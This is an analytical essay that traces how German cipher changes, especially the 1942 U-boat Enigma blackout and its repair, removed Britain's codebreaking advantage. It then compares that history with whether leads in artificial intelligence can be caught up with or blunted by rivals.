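# How rivals' countermeasures erase secret advantages, from wartime codebreaking to AI

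## What a codebreaking advantage consists of and how it can be lost

On 1 February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic and Mediterranean U-boats a new version of the Enigma cipher machine. British codebreakers had been reading the U-boats' radio messages since the previous summer, but from that day they no longer could. *E144* (2022), a Bletchley Park podcast episode about the loss, describes it as the codebreaking teams' "worst fears" come true.

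Those teams worked for the Government Code and Cypher School, Britain's codebreaking agency, at Bletchley Park, a country house between Oxford and Cambridge. The advantage they had lost was unusual because it depended on the enemy continuing to encipher messages in the same way. A state that secretly reads its enemy's messages learns the enemy's location and intentions, but the enemy can end this by changing its own equipment or paperwork, even if it doesn't know that anyone is reading them. It is harder to say whether a lead in artificial intelligence is fragile in the same way or would last and grow, and answering that requires being precise about what the codebreakers had.

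### Ciphers, codes and the Enigma key

O'Reilly's *Glossary of Terms, Abbreviations, and Acronyms* distinguishes ciphers from codes. A cipher hides a text by rearranging its letters or substituting others according to a key, while a code replaces whole words or phrases with arbitrary groups of letters or numbers. The German navy used both. Erskine, in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, describes how a U-boat reporting the weather first turned its report into short groups from a codebook and then enciphered the groups on Enigma. Reading the report therefore required both the key and the codebook.

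Enigma looked like a typewriter with a panel of lamps. Pressing a letter sent current through a plugboard, which swapped some letters in pairs, and then through three rotors with different internal wiring. A reflector then sent the current back by another path to light a lamp. The right-hand rotor moved on one step with every letter, so the substitution kept changing. The reflector made the machine work in both directions, so if O gave Q at some setting, Q gave O at that setting. It also prevented any letter from coming out as itself.

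Capturing a machine was not enough to read the messages. Copeland, in *Enigma*, puts the number of ways to set one up at more than a thousand million million, and the recipient had to match the sender's choice exactly. The choice had four parts:

- The rotor order, meaning which rotors went into the machine and in what sequence. The wartime army and air force picked three from a box of five, which gives 60 orders; the navy picked three from eight, which gives 336.
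- The ring settings. Each rotor carried a movable ring with the alphabet on it, and the setting fixed the ring's position against the wiring inside.
- The plugboard connections. Ten cables allow about 151 trillion arrangements.
- The starting position of the rotors, which the operator read as three letters through small windows. There are 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 of these.

Printed tables gave every operator on a network the first three parts, usually for one day at a time. The starting position varied from message to message, so the sender had to convey it in a part of the message called the indicator. Between the autumn of 1938 and May 1940, an army or air force operator made up two groups of three letters, say RBG and VAK. He sent VAK openly, turned his rotors to VAK, and typed RBGRBG. The lamps might show PRUKAC, which he sent as the indicator. He then turned the rotors to RBG and enciphered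 the message itself. The recipient set his rotors to VAK, typed PRUKAC, read RBGRBG, and knew where to begin.

The operator sent the three-letter group twice in case of bad reception, so the first and fourth letters of every indicator hid the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. Polish codebreakers built their methods on that repetition, and the methods could work only as long as German operators kept repeating the group.

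### Cribs and the bombe

The other method relied on cribs, pieces of a message's plain text that the codebreaker knew or guessed. German stations supplied many of them through habit. Copeland writes that one station reported every evening that its beacons were lit as ordered. The codebreaker first had to find where the crib belonged in the cipher text, which was much easier because the machine could not encipher a letter as itself.

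Alan Turing, the mathematician who designed the British bombe, worked through a message that begins DAEDAQOZ in cipher text and KEINE ZUSAETZE ("no additions") in plain text. If a codebreaker suspects that the first eight letters of the cipher text contain KEINEZ in encrypted form, it can fit in only three places.

| Cipher text | D | A | E | D | A | Q | O | Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
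| Crib from letter 1 | K | E | I | N | E | Z | | | Possible |
| Crib from letter 2 | | K | E | I | N | E | Z | | Impossible: E opposite E |
| Crib from letter 3 | | | K | E | I | N | E | Z | Impossible: Z opposite Z |

Bletchley Park called such a collision a "crash". A crash normally meant rejecting that position, according to a page of Bletchley's wartime vocabulary on the website Codes and Ciphers. In this example only the right position remains, but longer cipher texts leave more.

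A correctly placed crib still does not give the key. Testing every rotor order and starting position for a naval message means 336 × 17,576 cases, about 5.9 million, and each of them comes with trillions of possible plugboards. Turing's idea was to look for loops in the crib that hold whatever the plugboard is doing. In the example E becomes A at the second letter and again at the fifth. Write P for the plugboard's swaps, and S₂ and S₅ for the effect of the rotors and reflector at those two letters. Then P(A) = S₂(P(E)). Since every substitution also runs backwards, P(E) = S₅(P(A)), and putting the two together gives

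P(E) = S₅(S₂(P(E))).

So whichever letter the plugboard pairs with E, the rotors must carry it through both steps and back to itself. There are only 26 candidates for that letter. If none of them returns to itself at a given rotor position, codebreakers can rule out that position without guessing the rest of the plugboard.

The bombe was an electromechanical machine that wired copies of Enigma's rotors into such loops, ran through the positions, and stopped wherever it found no contradiction. Staff then tested each stop by hand. One loop lets many wrong positions through, so Turing's first design generally needed a crib with three or more loops. His colleague Gordon Welchman devised an extra circuit that allowed the bombe to work with fewer. The bombe did not find cribs, and Erskine writes, "Without cribs, the bombes were useless". The cribs came from what the Germans chose to send and how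 they phrased it.

### Access and capacity

The phrase "breaking Enigma" covers two different things, access and capacity. Access is the ability to read one system now. Capacity is the people, machines, records and methods an organisation can use to regain lost access or gain access to other systems.

Access to an Enigma network consisted of the current key and the means of finding the next day's, which were an attack that worked on the current indicator procedure, cribs that fitted the senders' current habits, and the codebook editions in force. Erskine counts at least 14 naval Enigma ciphers besides the main one for home waters, which Bletchley Park called Dolphin, and reading Dolphin did not mean reading the others. Capacity consisted of the trained staff, the bombes, the files of old decrypts and the mathematical techniques. Knowledge of the rotors' wiring falls somewhere between access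 and capacity, because it outlasted thousands of daily keys but would have been useless for any rotor the Germans withdrew.

Access and capacity can each exist without much of the other. By August 1940 Hut 8, the section that attacked naval Enigma, had obtained all eight naval rotors but still could not break the traffic. In June and July 1941 the position was reversed. Hut 8 worked from key lists that the Royal Navy had seized from two German weather ships and, Copeland reports, produced decrypts within an hour of receiving a message. This access would last only as long as the key lists were valid. But the staff learned so much about the traffic from the decrypts that from the beginning of August they could find the keys by analysis, so temporary access had become capacity.

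Bletchley Park built up this capacity over the course of the war. About thirty people assembled there in September 1939, and almost 9,000 worked there by 1945. It had five bombes in June 1941, fifteen that November, and around 200 at the end of the war. Its monthly output of Enigma decrypts more than doubled over 1942 and 1943, so the organisation as a whole was getting stronger even while the U-boat blackout cut off one of its most valuable sources.

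Still, codebreaking capacity depends partly on access. Copeland points out that codebreakers must already be reading the traffic to find cribs, because that is how they learn what a weather station sends every night. If an organisation were shut out for long enough, its cribs would go out of date, even if its machines still worked. A blackout therefore weakens the ability to break later messages, as well as causing codebreakers to miss current ones. How much it does so depends on how long it lasts and whether neighbouring systems remain readable.

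### How an advantage ends

A codebreaking advantage ends most abruptly when the target changes its system. A new rotor, indicator procedure or codebook edition can be enough, and the target chooses the day it takes effect. The codebreaker loses access but keeps its staff and machines, and may get back in. The change also burdens the target, which has to distribute new equipment or tables to every station on the network.

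An advantage can also end when each side can read the other's ciphers. German codebreakers read an Allied convoy cipher during part of the war. This did not reduce what Bletchley Park could decrypt, but an advantage is a difference between two sides, so it narrows when the other side gains the same ability.

Or the target may limit its losses without changing its cipher or gaining a matching ability. German messages sent by land-line did not reach British interception stations, so Britain's ability to attack the cipher made no difference for those messages. The naval codebooks are a better example of deliberate harm limitation. Erskine explains that they shortened signals as a precaution against direction-finding, which locates a transmitter by taking bearings on it from shore. The direction-finding stations still worked, but they had less time to take bearings on a shorter transmission.

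All of these are countermeasures in the broad sense of changes by the target that reduce an opponent's advantage, whether or not the target knows the advantage exists. A target can make such changes as a routine precaution, without suspecting a particular leak. German networks changed keys daily because cipher staff knew that sending too many messages on one setting was dangerous in principle. The navy also periodically replaced the printed tables of letter pairs that disguised Naval Enigma's indicators. When a new set came into force on 15 June 1941, Hut 8 had to reconstruct it, with help from captured keys. Replacing a codebook can also hurt codebreakers even if the book was not meant as a defence against them. The weather book existed to keep transmissions short, but it became a source of cribs once Britain had a copy, so a new edition could take those cribs away.

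The change of February 1942 is a less clear example because it went beyond routine renewal. Sale's *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* lists a separate key, a fourth rotor and a new reflector. According to the history website Cipher Machines and Cryptology, the U-boat commander Karl Dönitz had grown suspicious of his falling results and insisted on better security even after German intelligence assured him that Enigma was unbreakable. Secrecy therefore lowers a codebreaker's risk of losing access but does not remove it, since a routine codebook change can end access even when the secret is perfectly kept.

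### The question about artificial intelligence

A state or company leads in artificial intelligence when it has a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, that can do things its rivals' models cannot. The lead can disappear if rivals catch up through their own research, by hiring the leader's staff, by imitation or by theft. Rivals may also make the lead less useful without catching up, for example by repairing the software that the stronger model would have broken into or by feeding false data to the systems it guides.

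Catching up and blunting need different evidence. Catching up is measured by the lag, the time between the leader's reaching some level of capability and a follower's reaching it. Blunting affects how much a given lag is worth, which even a precise measurement of the lag does not show. A lag of a few months could be decisive if the leader can do something irreversible in that time, while a lag of years could matter little if cheap defences deal with most of what the stronger model can do.

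Laird (2026), in *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age*, merges blunting an advantage with catching up to it. His essay treats the wartime contest as an early form of competition in AI. He expects adversaries to probe models for weaknesses, attack their data and saturate automated sensors, which are all ways of blunting an advantage. He then concludes that no side will hold a monopoly on today's AI advantages for long, which is a claim about catching up. A rival can fool a sensor without acquiring the model behind it. Laird offers no measurements for either claim, so the essay is better read as a hypothesis than as support for one.

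If an AI model finds a hundred unknown flaws in a rival's networks, the list provides access, which the rival can remove by fixing the flaws one by one. The model, the computing power it runs on and the people who built it look much more like capacity, which the rival can't remove by changing its own procedures. These advantages may even compound if a strong model speeds up the research that leads to its successor. A lead in AI therefore resembles U-boat cribs to the extent that its value lies in particular openings that the other side controls.

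The wartime cases provide the most detailed evidence on how codebreaking advantages are lost, including dates and often the effort that repairs took. Their main weakness is selection, because the known cases are the ones that governments later chose to release. Britain kept the Enigma break a state secret for nearly thirty years after the war, and Lendl notes that history books had to be rewritten when publications began. The internal history of Hut 8 stayed secret until 1996. Sources that are still producing, or whose loss remains embarrassing, are missing from the record, and nobody can say in which direction they would shift the evidence.

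Formal models of when to use a perishable advantage make the logic explicit, but their answers depend on assumed rates of discovery. Data on software exploits can supply some of those rates, though only for flaws that somebody eventually found and documented, just as the historical record of codebreaking is limited to what has been declassified. Measurements of the gap between AI models bear directly on catching up, but they mostly compare models that companies have released, and a laboratory can hold back its best system. The tests they use may also be poor measures of strategic usefulness. Models of AI races address whether a gap will widen, but they depend heavily on a guess about how much AI accelerates its own development. The closest evidence on blunting an advantage comes from strategic analysis and recent practice in cyber defence. The analysis often relies on analogy, and the practice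 is so new that much of what outsiders know about its results comes from the companies doing the defending.

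## The U-boat cipher blackout of 1942 and its repair

Hut 8 had been reading German naval Enigma regularly for only eight months when it lost the ability to read the U-boats' messages on 1 February 1942. It took more than ten months to regain it. Both the loss and the slow recovery follow from how Hut 8 had worked in 1941, when the Atlantic U-boats still shared the home-waters key, Dolphin, with surface ships.

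### Reading Dolphin in 1941

Erskine lists three reasons why naval Enigma was so hard to break. Eight rotors gave 336 possible orders. Hut 8 had almost no cribs. Naval operators took their starting positions from a printed indicator book, so they could not choose them carelessly, and they disguised the indicators with the tables of letter pairs, known as bigram tables.

Captured papers got Hut 8 past these obstacles. In March 1941 a commando raid on the Lofoten Islands, off Norway, took the February key list from a trawler, the *Krebs*. The messages this list decrypted were too old to help the fleet, but Hut 8 used them to reconstruct the bigram tables. *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park* (Erskine, 2008) describes the method. The word EINS ("one") appeared in about 90 per cent of genuine signals. Staff took a day whose key they knew, enciphered EINS at all 16,900 machine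 positions, and searched that day's messages for the resulting four-letter groups. Suppose EINS at position UCL gave XIDP, and a message contained XIDP. Staff set an Enigma to UCL and typed in the cipher text from that point. About one time in four it came out as something like EINS VIER ("one four"), which meant the position was right and would yield up to three entries in the tables. If EINS was followed by nonsense, as in EINS XGWU, the match was a coincidence.

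Once it had the tables, Hut 8 could use Banburismus, a statistical method that Turing invented to reduce the number of rotor orders the bombes had to test. The tables showed which of a day's messages had starting positions that shared their first two letters. Two such messages ran through some of the same machine positions, a few letters apart. Staff compared them at every offset up to 25 letters in either direction and looked for places where the letters matched. At the true offset, identical plain letters had become identical cipher letters, so matches were more common than chance would produce. After enough of these comparisons, staff knew which rotors were in the right-hand and middle slots, which left between 3 and 60 orders to test.

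Hut 8 could not have kept up without this saving. In June 1941 it could generally use one bombe, which managed about 50 runs a day. Testing all 336 rotor orders would have taken that bombe almost a week, while testing 60 took little more than a day. The rotor order usually stayed in force for two days, so on the second day a single run of under 20 minutes was enough if there was a crib. But Banburismus needed at least 300 messages a day, and ideally 400.

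The best cribs came from weather reports that U-boats encoded with the short weather book, the *Wetterkurzschlüssel*. A shore station deciphered each report and sent it to a central weather office, which broadcast the data to ships in a different cipher. Bletchley's weather section, Hut 10, had been reading that cipher since February 1941. Once the Royal Navy seized a copy of the weather book from the weather ship *München* in May, Hut 8 could work back from the broadcast to the letters the U-boat's operator must have typed. Other cribs came from a dockyard hand cipher, in which the Germans sometimes repeated Enigma messages. The Royal Air Force laid mines so that the Germans would announce in both ciphers that they had cleared a channel.

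This arrangement was easy to upset. On 29 November 1941 the German navy brought in new bigram tables, and Banburismus stopped. Breaking the next day's Dolphin key took all twelve of Bletchley's working bombes; another four were out of order. Hut 8 resumed Banburismus in January only because a British raiding force had captured the new tables and a new indicator book from the patrol boat *Geier* on 26 December.

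### Three changes in twelve days

The German navy then made three more changes. On 20 January 1942 it replaced the short weather book with a second edition. On 1 February it moved the Atlantic and Mediterranean U-boats to their own key, which the Germans called Triton and Bletchley called Shark, and brought the new four-rotor machine, M4, into service on that key.

The navy gave the U-boats a separate key because it was dividing its growing wireless traffic among more keys, so that no single one carried too much. In *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic*, papers from a 1977 symposium, the German naval historian Rohwer, who contributed alongside the wartime intelligence officers Beesly and Knowles, counts a daily average of 192 wireless U-boat messages in 1939, 473 in 1941 and 1,200 in 1942. He lists other precautions from the same period, including a new codebook for the U-boats' short signals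 and a disguise for the grid squares they used to report positions. With the separate key in use, Hut 8 could no longer read the U-boats' messages by solving Dolphin each day.

M4 was weaker than it looked. It split the old reflector into two thin parts, one of which was a fourth rotor called Beta. Beta fitted only in that slot, and the operator still picked the other three rotors from eight, so there were still 336 possible orders rather than the 3,024 that four interchangeable rotors out of nine would have given. Beta also stood still while the operator typed, so its 26 positions had the same effect as a choice of 26 different reflectors.

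Hut 8 knew Beta's wiring before February, thanks to German mistakes. Sale's *The Doldrums Again* quotes two signals from 17 December 1941. In the first, the U-boat command's radio station announced that it had enciphered an earlier message wrongly. It repeated the contents, a report from U-131 that it could still dive after four destroyers had hunted it. The second signal, sent less than two hours later, explained that the faulty message would decipher "with setting B", one step from Beta's neutral position, A. Hut 8 could therefore compare the known text with its encipherment at that setting.

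M4 was still slow to break once its wiring was known. For each rotor order, a three-rotor bombe had to repeat its work at all 26 positions of Beta. Erskine's figures for a run of 60 orders are 17 hours against a three-rotor machine and 442 hours against M4. The other rows here scale those figures up or down.

| Rotor orders tested by one bombe | Three-rotor Enigma | M4, all 26 positions of Beta |
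|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 minutes | 7.4 hours |
| 60 | 17 hours | 442 hours (18 days) |
| 336 | 95 hours (4 days) | 2,475 hours (103 days) |

These times seem to leave out the work between runs. *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), a US National Security Agency history, puts the time for changing a bombe's drums at ten minutes per rotor order. Adding that to 17 minutes gives 27, close to the 29 implied by 50 runs a day.

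M4 also ended Banburismus for Shark. Two messages ran through the same machine positions only if the Beta rotor was set to the same letter in both, so the usable traffic fell by a factor of 26. Hut 8 would have needed about 7,800 messages a day to have 300 it could compare. Rohwer's count suggests it had roughly a sixth of that.

Even so, Shark could in principle be broken. Twelve working bombes, about what Bletchley had at the end of 1941, could have tested a crib on 60 wheel orders in 37 hours, or on all 336 in less than nine days. Bletchley would have had to neglect every other Enigma key meanwhile, a severe sacrifice for one or two days' messages, but it might have done so now and then if it had a crib it trusted. The new weather book had taken away its best source of such cribs.

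In *Breaking Shark on the Short Weather Signals*, Sale attributes the blackout mainly to the lack of four-rotor bombes and the shortage of three-rotor ones. Erskine stresses the cribs, and the way the blackout ended supports him, since Hut 8 needed a codebook to re-enter Shark and did so six months before the first four-rotor bombe came into service. The shortage of bombes also mattered, because a larger stock would have let Hut 8 try weaker cribs, and even with the codebook it needed hundreds of bombe runs to get back in.

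While Shark was unreadable, the Admiralty's Operational Intelligence Centre, which turned decrypts into warnings for ships, still had some intelligence on U-boats. Beesly, who worked in its submarine tracking room, recalls that Dolphin still carried signals to and from the escorts that took U-boats in and out of port. Signals in the key used by training boats in the Baltic showed that the fleet was growing. But once a boat reached the open Atlantic, the trackers had to rely on direction-finding, air photographs, sightings and their knowledge of how Dönitz thought.

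### The neutral setting and the books from U-559

M4's great weakness was its compatibility with the three-rotor Enigma. Only the U-boats and the naval high command had the new machine, so it needed a setting for exchanging messages with the older one. With Beta at A and the matching reflector in place, M4 enciphered exactly like the three-rotor model. U-boats sent their weather reports in this mode, without the protection of the fourth rotor but with the same rotor order, ring settings and plugboard as the rest of the day's traffic. If Hut 8 could break one weather report, it had only 26 positions of Beta left to try on an ordinary message from that day.

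The weakness existed from the start, so the 17-hour attack was always possible in principle. But its cribs depended on the second edition of the weather book, which Hut 8 did not have and could get only by luck. Erskine reports that in 1942 the British apparently ruled out a special raid for Shark material because it might alarm the Germans and end Bletchley's access to Dolphin.

Sale's *The Documents recovered from U559* describes how, on 30 October 1942, a flying boat picked up U-559 on radar in the eastern Mediterranean, and destroyers attacked it with depth charges until it surfaced and its crew abandoned it. Lieutenant Anthony Fasson, Able Seaman Colin Grazier and Tommy Brown, a 16-year-old canteen assistant, boarded the submarine from HMS *Petard*. Fasson found papers in the captain's cabin and passed them up to Brown. Fasson and Grazier then went back for equipment, almost certainly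 the Enigma machine, and drowned when the boat suddenly sank. The Admiralty had ordered crews to make every effort to capture an Enigma, but Hut 8 did not need one because it had known the new wiring for almost a year.

The papers included the second edition of the weather book and a current copy of the short-signal book, the *Kurzsignalheft*, which U-boats used to report convoys. They reached Bletchley on 24 November, more than three weeks after the capture, and Erskine has found no explanation for the delay.

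Sale reconstructs the kind of crib the weather book gave. The intercepted signal has eleven enciphered letters. From Hut 10's weather broadcast and a direction-finding fix on the U-boat, the codebreakers work out the weather it must have observed, and then look up the letter for each condition in the book:

| Letter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
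| Crib | Z | Y | R | Q | S | O | V | K | V | Q | M |
| Cipher text | K | Q | J | M | U | A | U | J | S | Z | L |

S stands opposite U at the fifth letter, U opposite V at the seventh, and V opposite S at the ninth, forming a loop of the kind the bombe tested. With real signals, the method worked only if the fix on the U-boat was right, Hut 10 had read the broadcast, and the German operator had encoded the weather correctly and in order, which he often failed to do. Sale tried more than 50 starting positions before he found an example this good. Even with this one, a bombe would have stopped at about ten false solutions for each rotor order.

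On 13 December 1942 Hut 8 broke into Shark, and Bletchley sent the Admiralty the positions of more than a dozen Atlantic U-boats. According to Rohwer, the delay in reading Shark was up to three days at the end of December. In January the codebreakers were often reading it as it arrived, and for most of February the delay seldom exceeded 24 hours.

### Why the second blackout lasted nine days

A third edition of the weather book took effect on 10 March 1943, and the weather cribs disappeared again. Hut 8 had warned the Admiralty that it might lose Shark for "some considerable period, perhaps extending to months". But it solved the traffic of 16 March on the 18th and was reading Shark again by the 19th.

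It did this with the other book from U-559, the short-signal book, which U-boats used to reduce a convoy sighting report to a few code groups. Cipher Machines and Cryptology's *Kurzsignale on German U-boats* estimates that a practised operator could transmit one in about 20 seconds. In Sale's reconstruction the signals have 22 letters. The British used bearings on the transmitter to work out which convoy the U-boat had found. They already knew that convoy's position, course and speed, so they could look up the code groups for "convoy sighted", the grid square and the rest. The last two letters, which identified the U-boat, remained unknown. A captured list of indicators gave each message's starting position, so the codebreakers could line up several signals and combine them into one bombe test. The U-boats sent these reports in three-rotor mode too.

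The method worked best when U-boats were finding convoys, since every sighting gave Hut 8 another message whose contents it could guess. Hut 8 broke Shark for 90 of the 112 days up to the end of June, though some of those solutions came a week or more late. Bletchley didn't solve the traffic for a few days in 1943 until 1945, and it never solved the traffic for some others.

Hut 8 recovered in nine days in March 1943, compared with ten months in 1942, mostly because the Germans changed less. In early 1942 they had changed the key, the machine and the weather book almost together, and by Rohwer's account the short-signal codebook as well. In March 1943 they changed only the weather book. Hut 8 still had the short-signal book, knew about the neutral setting, and had three months of recent decrypts showing how U-boats phrased their reports. If the Germans had replaced the short-signal book on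 the same day, Hut 8 would have had neither book as a source of cribs, and the first four-rotor bombe was still three months away. Hut 8's gloomy forecast was therefore reasonable, and its capacity explains only part of the quick recovery.

On 1 July 1943 the Germans introduced a second version of the fourth rotor, Gamma, with its own thin reflector, and this time Bletchley did not know the wiring. Hut 8 read no Shark traffic until 19 July, when it recovered the key for the 16th and used it to work out the wiring. Allied forces had already captured both parts in North Africa but had not sent them to England because they believed Bletchley had all the rotors it needed.

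The lasting repair came from four-rotor bombes. British ones entered service in June 1943 and American ones in August. Some July and August keys still took as long as 26 days to solve, but from September Hut 8 generally broke Shark within 24 hours. By mid-November the US Navy had 50 such bombes running and was installing 30 more, and at the end of the year its codebreaking unit in Washington took over the work on Shark. Restoring dependable reading had taken 19 months from February 1942 and had required American industrial resources as well as British ones.

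### Ships lost and ships saved

Merchant losses in 1942 were enormous. Keegan's *The Battle of the Atlantic* (2007) gives monthly sinkings of 129 ships in June, 136 in July and 117 in August. The blackout may not explain all of the year's losses, because Rohwer thinks it had only limited consequences before July. Until then the U-boats were hunting singly off the Americas, where they had little need of radio orders, so Hut 8 would have had less to read even if it could have broken the cipher.

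U-boats found so many targets off the American coast because the United States did not at first organise its coastal shipping into escorted convoys. Beesly recalls that British intelligence detected the campaign in advance and warned Washington, which had no centre like the Admiralty's to act on the warning. The warning saved few ships. Convoys began along the east coast in mid-May, and U-boats kept away from escorted shipping. That summer the First Sea Lord judged that coastal convoys had "produced the anticipated decrease in losses", according to a chapter of British naval history also titled *The Battle of the Atlantic*.

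The blackout's effect is easier to see from July 1942, when the U-boats began to return to the ocean convoy routes. Rohwer calculated how many North Atlantic convoys the U-boats intercepted when Bletchley could read their signals and how many when it could not.

| Period | Reading of U-boat signals | Convoys intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 1941 | Current | 4% |
| September to December 1941 | Short delays | 18% |
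| July to December 1942 | None until mid-December | 34% |
| Early 1943 | Often current | 20% |

This is the best available evidence of the damage the blackout did, because a larger fleet does not explain the rise from 18 to 34 per cent. An average of 24 U-boats were on the route in late 1942, only slightly more than in late 1941. The fall to 20 per cent in early 1943 is even more striking, because about 40 boats were at sea by then.

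But other things also changed between the two autumns. According to Keegan, German codebreakers were reading the Allied convoy cipher throughout 1942, which helped U-boats find convoys whether or not Bletchley could read Shark. U-boats had also acquired Metox, a receiver that warned them of Allied radar. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Atlantic Volume 3 Technical Intelligence from Allied Communications Intelligence* concludes from U-boat radio traffic that Metox had temporarily defeated that radar in late 1942. Metox would have protected U-boats without leading them to convoys, so it would have affected the number of ships sunk more than Rohwer's percentages.

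Escorts reduced the U-boats' advantage. They had direction-finders that could locate a shadowing U-boat when it transmitted, and more than half of the intercepted convoys were attacked by two boats at most. Even so, U-boats sank 89 ships totalling 583,690 tons in October 1942, according to the International Churchill Society (2024). An account from the Naval History and Heritage Command estimates that Atlantic convoy losses in the second half of 1942 were three times those of a year earlier. It attributes the increase only "partly" to the loss of Enigma, and the evidence doesn't support a more exact share.

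Estimates of the shipping that codebreaking saved are less certain, because they depend on how many ships would have sunk without it. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992), a lecture by a Bletchley veteran who became a Cambridge historian, reports that in 1941 U-boats sank 282,000 tons a month in the four months before July and 120,000 tons a month in the rest of the year. Hinsley cites a calculation that Ultra, the intelligence from decrypts, saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships. The difference between his two rates accounts for just under a million tons over six months. The rest allows for the greater number of U-boats at sea, assuming that the extra boats would have sunk as much shipping each as the old ones. Germany also moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean in those months. Erskine calls an estimate of 1.5 to 2 million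 tons "over-simplistic" and prefers to speak of hundreds of thousands.

He suggests that after the break into Shark, decrypts probably helped to save between 500,000 and 750,000 tons of shipping in December 1942 and January 1943. If that is roughly right, each month of blackout on the convoy routes could have led to the loss of a few hundred thousand tons. This estimate can't be applied to the spring of 1942, when the U-boats had little convoy traffic to attack and Hut 8 had little radio traffic to read.

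The advantage had limits. In the first twenty days of March 1943, U-boats sank 40 of the 202 ships in four eastbound convoys. Rohwer, speaking in 1977, blamed a fourth rotor that he believed the Germans had only just switched on. Erskine later dated the rotor to February 1942, but there certainly was a gap in decryption that March, which he attributed to the new weather book. Hinsley instead blames the losses on the number of U-boats at sea, which was by then so large that no route avoided them all and decrypts could not have kept every convoy clear.

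From the end of March the Allies increasingly sank the U-boats instead of avoiding them. Long-range aircraft closed the gap in mid-ocean air cover, escorts had better radar and direction-finding, and aircraft carriers began to take part. The Allies used decrypts to decide where to send these forces. Dönitz withdrew his boats from the North Atlantic in May.

Historians disagree about what would have happened if Shark had remained unbroken. Rohwer ranks Ultra first among the causes of the Allied victory that spring and thinks the turning point would otherwise have come months later. According to HistoryNet, the historian David Kahn estimated that failing to break the cipher would have delayed the Normandy invasion until 1945. Hinsley's estimate is 1946, but he imagines a war with no Ultra at all, including in North Africa, so the longer delay can't be attributed to one naval cipher. Those who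 worked with the decrypts might be inclined to rate them highly, but Rohwer, who had served in the German navy, did too. Keegan, in the text reprinted by the Naval Historical Society of Australia, contrasts Hinsley's estimate with the heavily documented work of the historian Clay Blair, who thought that most accounts exaggerated the U-boat threat.

Erskine credits the three men who boarded U-559 with saving many lives, but concludes that the U-boats "would still have been defeated in the long run" if the Allies had been unable to read Shark. He thinks the Allies would have gained control of the Atlantic in the second half of 1943 at the earliest, with more lives lost. Hinsley also expects that Allied shipbuilding and the destruction of U-boats would have prevailed in the end. Ten months without the cipher increased Allied losses in the Atlantic, but the Allies kept the shipyards, aircraft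 and escorts that eventually won the campaign.

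## Changes to army and air force ciphers, 1937 to 1945

The German navy made several changes within two weeks in early 1942, which shut Hut 8 out of the U-boat traffic for ten months. The army and air force changed their Enigma procedures more often, but usually one thing at a time. Until 1939, three Polish mathematicians in Warsaw dealt with these changes. Hut 6, the section at Bletchley Park that attacked army and air force Enigma, then took over their methods and knowledge of the rotors.

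### The doubled indicator

The Poles broke Enigma by exploiting a mistake in how operators told each other the machine's starting position. In *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe*, Welchman (1986) reconstructs their work from the writings of Marian Rejewski, who made the first break in 1932. Welchman had built up Hut 6 without learning much of this history, and he wrote the article partly to correct errors in his earlier book.

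Until September 1938 each operator typed his chosen three letters twice, as he did later, but he did not choose where to set his rotors while typing them. The daily key fixed one position for the whole network, called the indicator setting, so every indicator that day came from the same six machine positions. Welchman gives three from a single day:

| Indicator | First letter | Fourth letter |
|---|---|---|
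| DMQ VBN | D | V |
| VON PUY | V | P |
| PUC FMG | P | F |

In the first message, Enigma enciphered an unknown letter as D at the first position and as V at the fourth. Enigma works in both directions, so D at the first position always stood for that unknown letter, and any other indicator that day beginning with D must have V in fourth place. Rejewski joined these pairs into chains. D leads to V, V to P and P to F, and in this example the chain returns to D after ten letters. The full alphabet falls into chains of 10, 10, 2, 2, 1 and 1 letters. The second and fifth letters give another set of chains, as do the third and sixth. About 60 messages were enough to complete all three sets.

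The plugboard changed which letters appeared in a chain but not the chain's length. If P is the plugboard's swaps and R is the combined effect of the rotors at the first and fourth positions, the Poles observed P, then R, then P again. When R carries A to B, the observed pattern carries P(A) to P(B), so a ten-letter chain still has ten letters after the plugboard relabels them. Chain lengths therefore depended only on the rotor order and the starting position. The Poles could ignore the trillions of possible plugboard settings and consider only the 6 × 17,576 = 105,456 combinations that three rotors allowed.

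The Poles could therefore list the chain lengths for every combination and look up each day's pattern. Chains always come in pairs of equal length, so each set corresponds to one of the 101 ways to write 13 as a sum of positive whole numbers. Three sets give 101³, or about 1.03 million, possible patterns. This is roughly ten times the number of machine settings, so a day's pattern usually matched only a few entries.

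To make the list, the Poles had to know how the rotors were wired. In December 1932 Rejewski received German operating instructions and the key tables for that September and October, which French intelligence had obtained from a German traitor. The rotor order changed between the two months, which fell in different quarters of the year. This put a different rotor in the right-hand slot each month, so he could calculate the wiring of both. He then worked out the wiring of the third rotor and the reflector. He was stuck for a while until he guessed that the keyboard was wired to the rotors in alphabetical order. In January 1933 the Poles began to read current messages.

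For the next few years the Poles found each day's key by a laborious hand procedure that Rejewski called the grill method. It worked best when the plugboard swapped few letters. In October 1936 the Germans began to change the rotor order daily and to use between five and eight plugboard cables instead of six, so the Poles turned to the catalogue. To compile it, they built a device called the cyclometer, which linked two sets of rotors three steps apart and lit lamps to show the chain lengths. Filling in the cards took more than a year, but after that, finding a daily key usually took 10 to 20 minutes.

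### The new reflector and the new indicator procedure

Soon after the Poles completed the catalogue, the Germans replaced the reflector. Welchman dates the change to 2 November 1937, while other accounts give 1 November. Every chain length depended on the reflector's wiring, so all the cards became useless. The Poles still had the cyclometer and knew how to use it, but remaking the cards took most of another year. In the meantime they had only their slower methods.

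The new catalogue can't have been useful for long. On 15 September 1938 the Germans told army and air force operators to choose their own indicator setting for each message and to send it unenciphered. The indicators were no longer all enciphered at the same six positions, so the Poles could not join them into chains. According to Welchman, every technique the Poles had used until then depended on the shared setting. But operators still typed their three-letter message key twice, and Rejewski estimated that the Poles found two ways to exploit this within one or two weeks.

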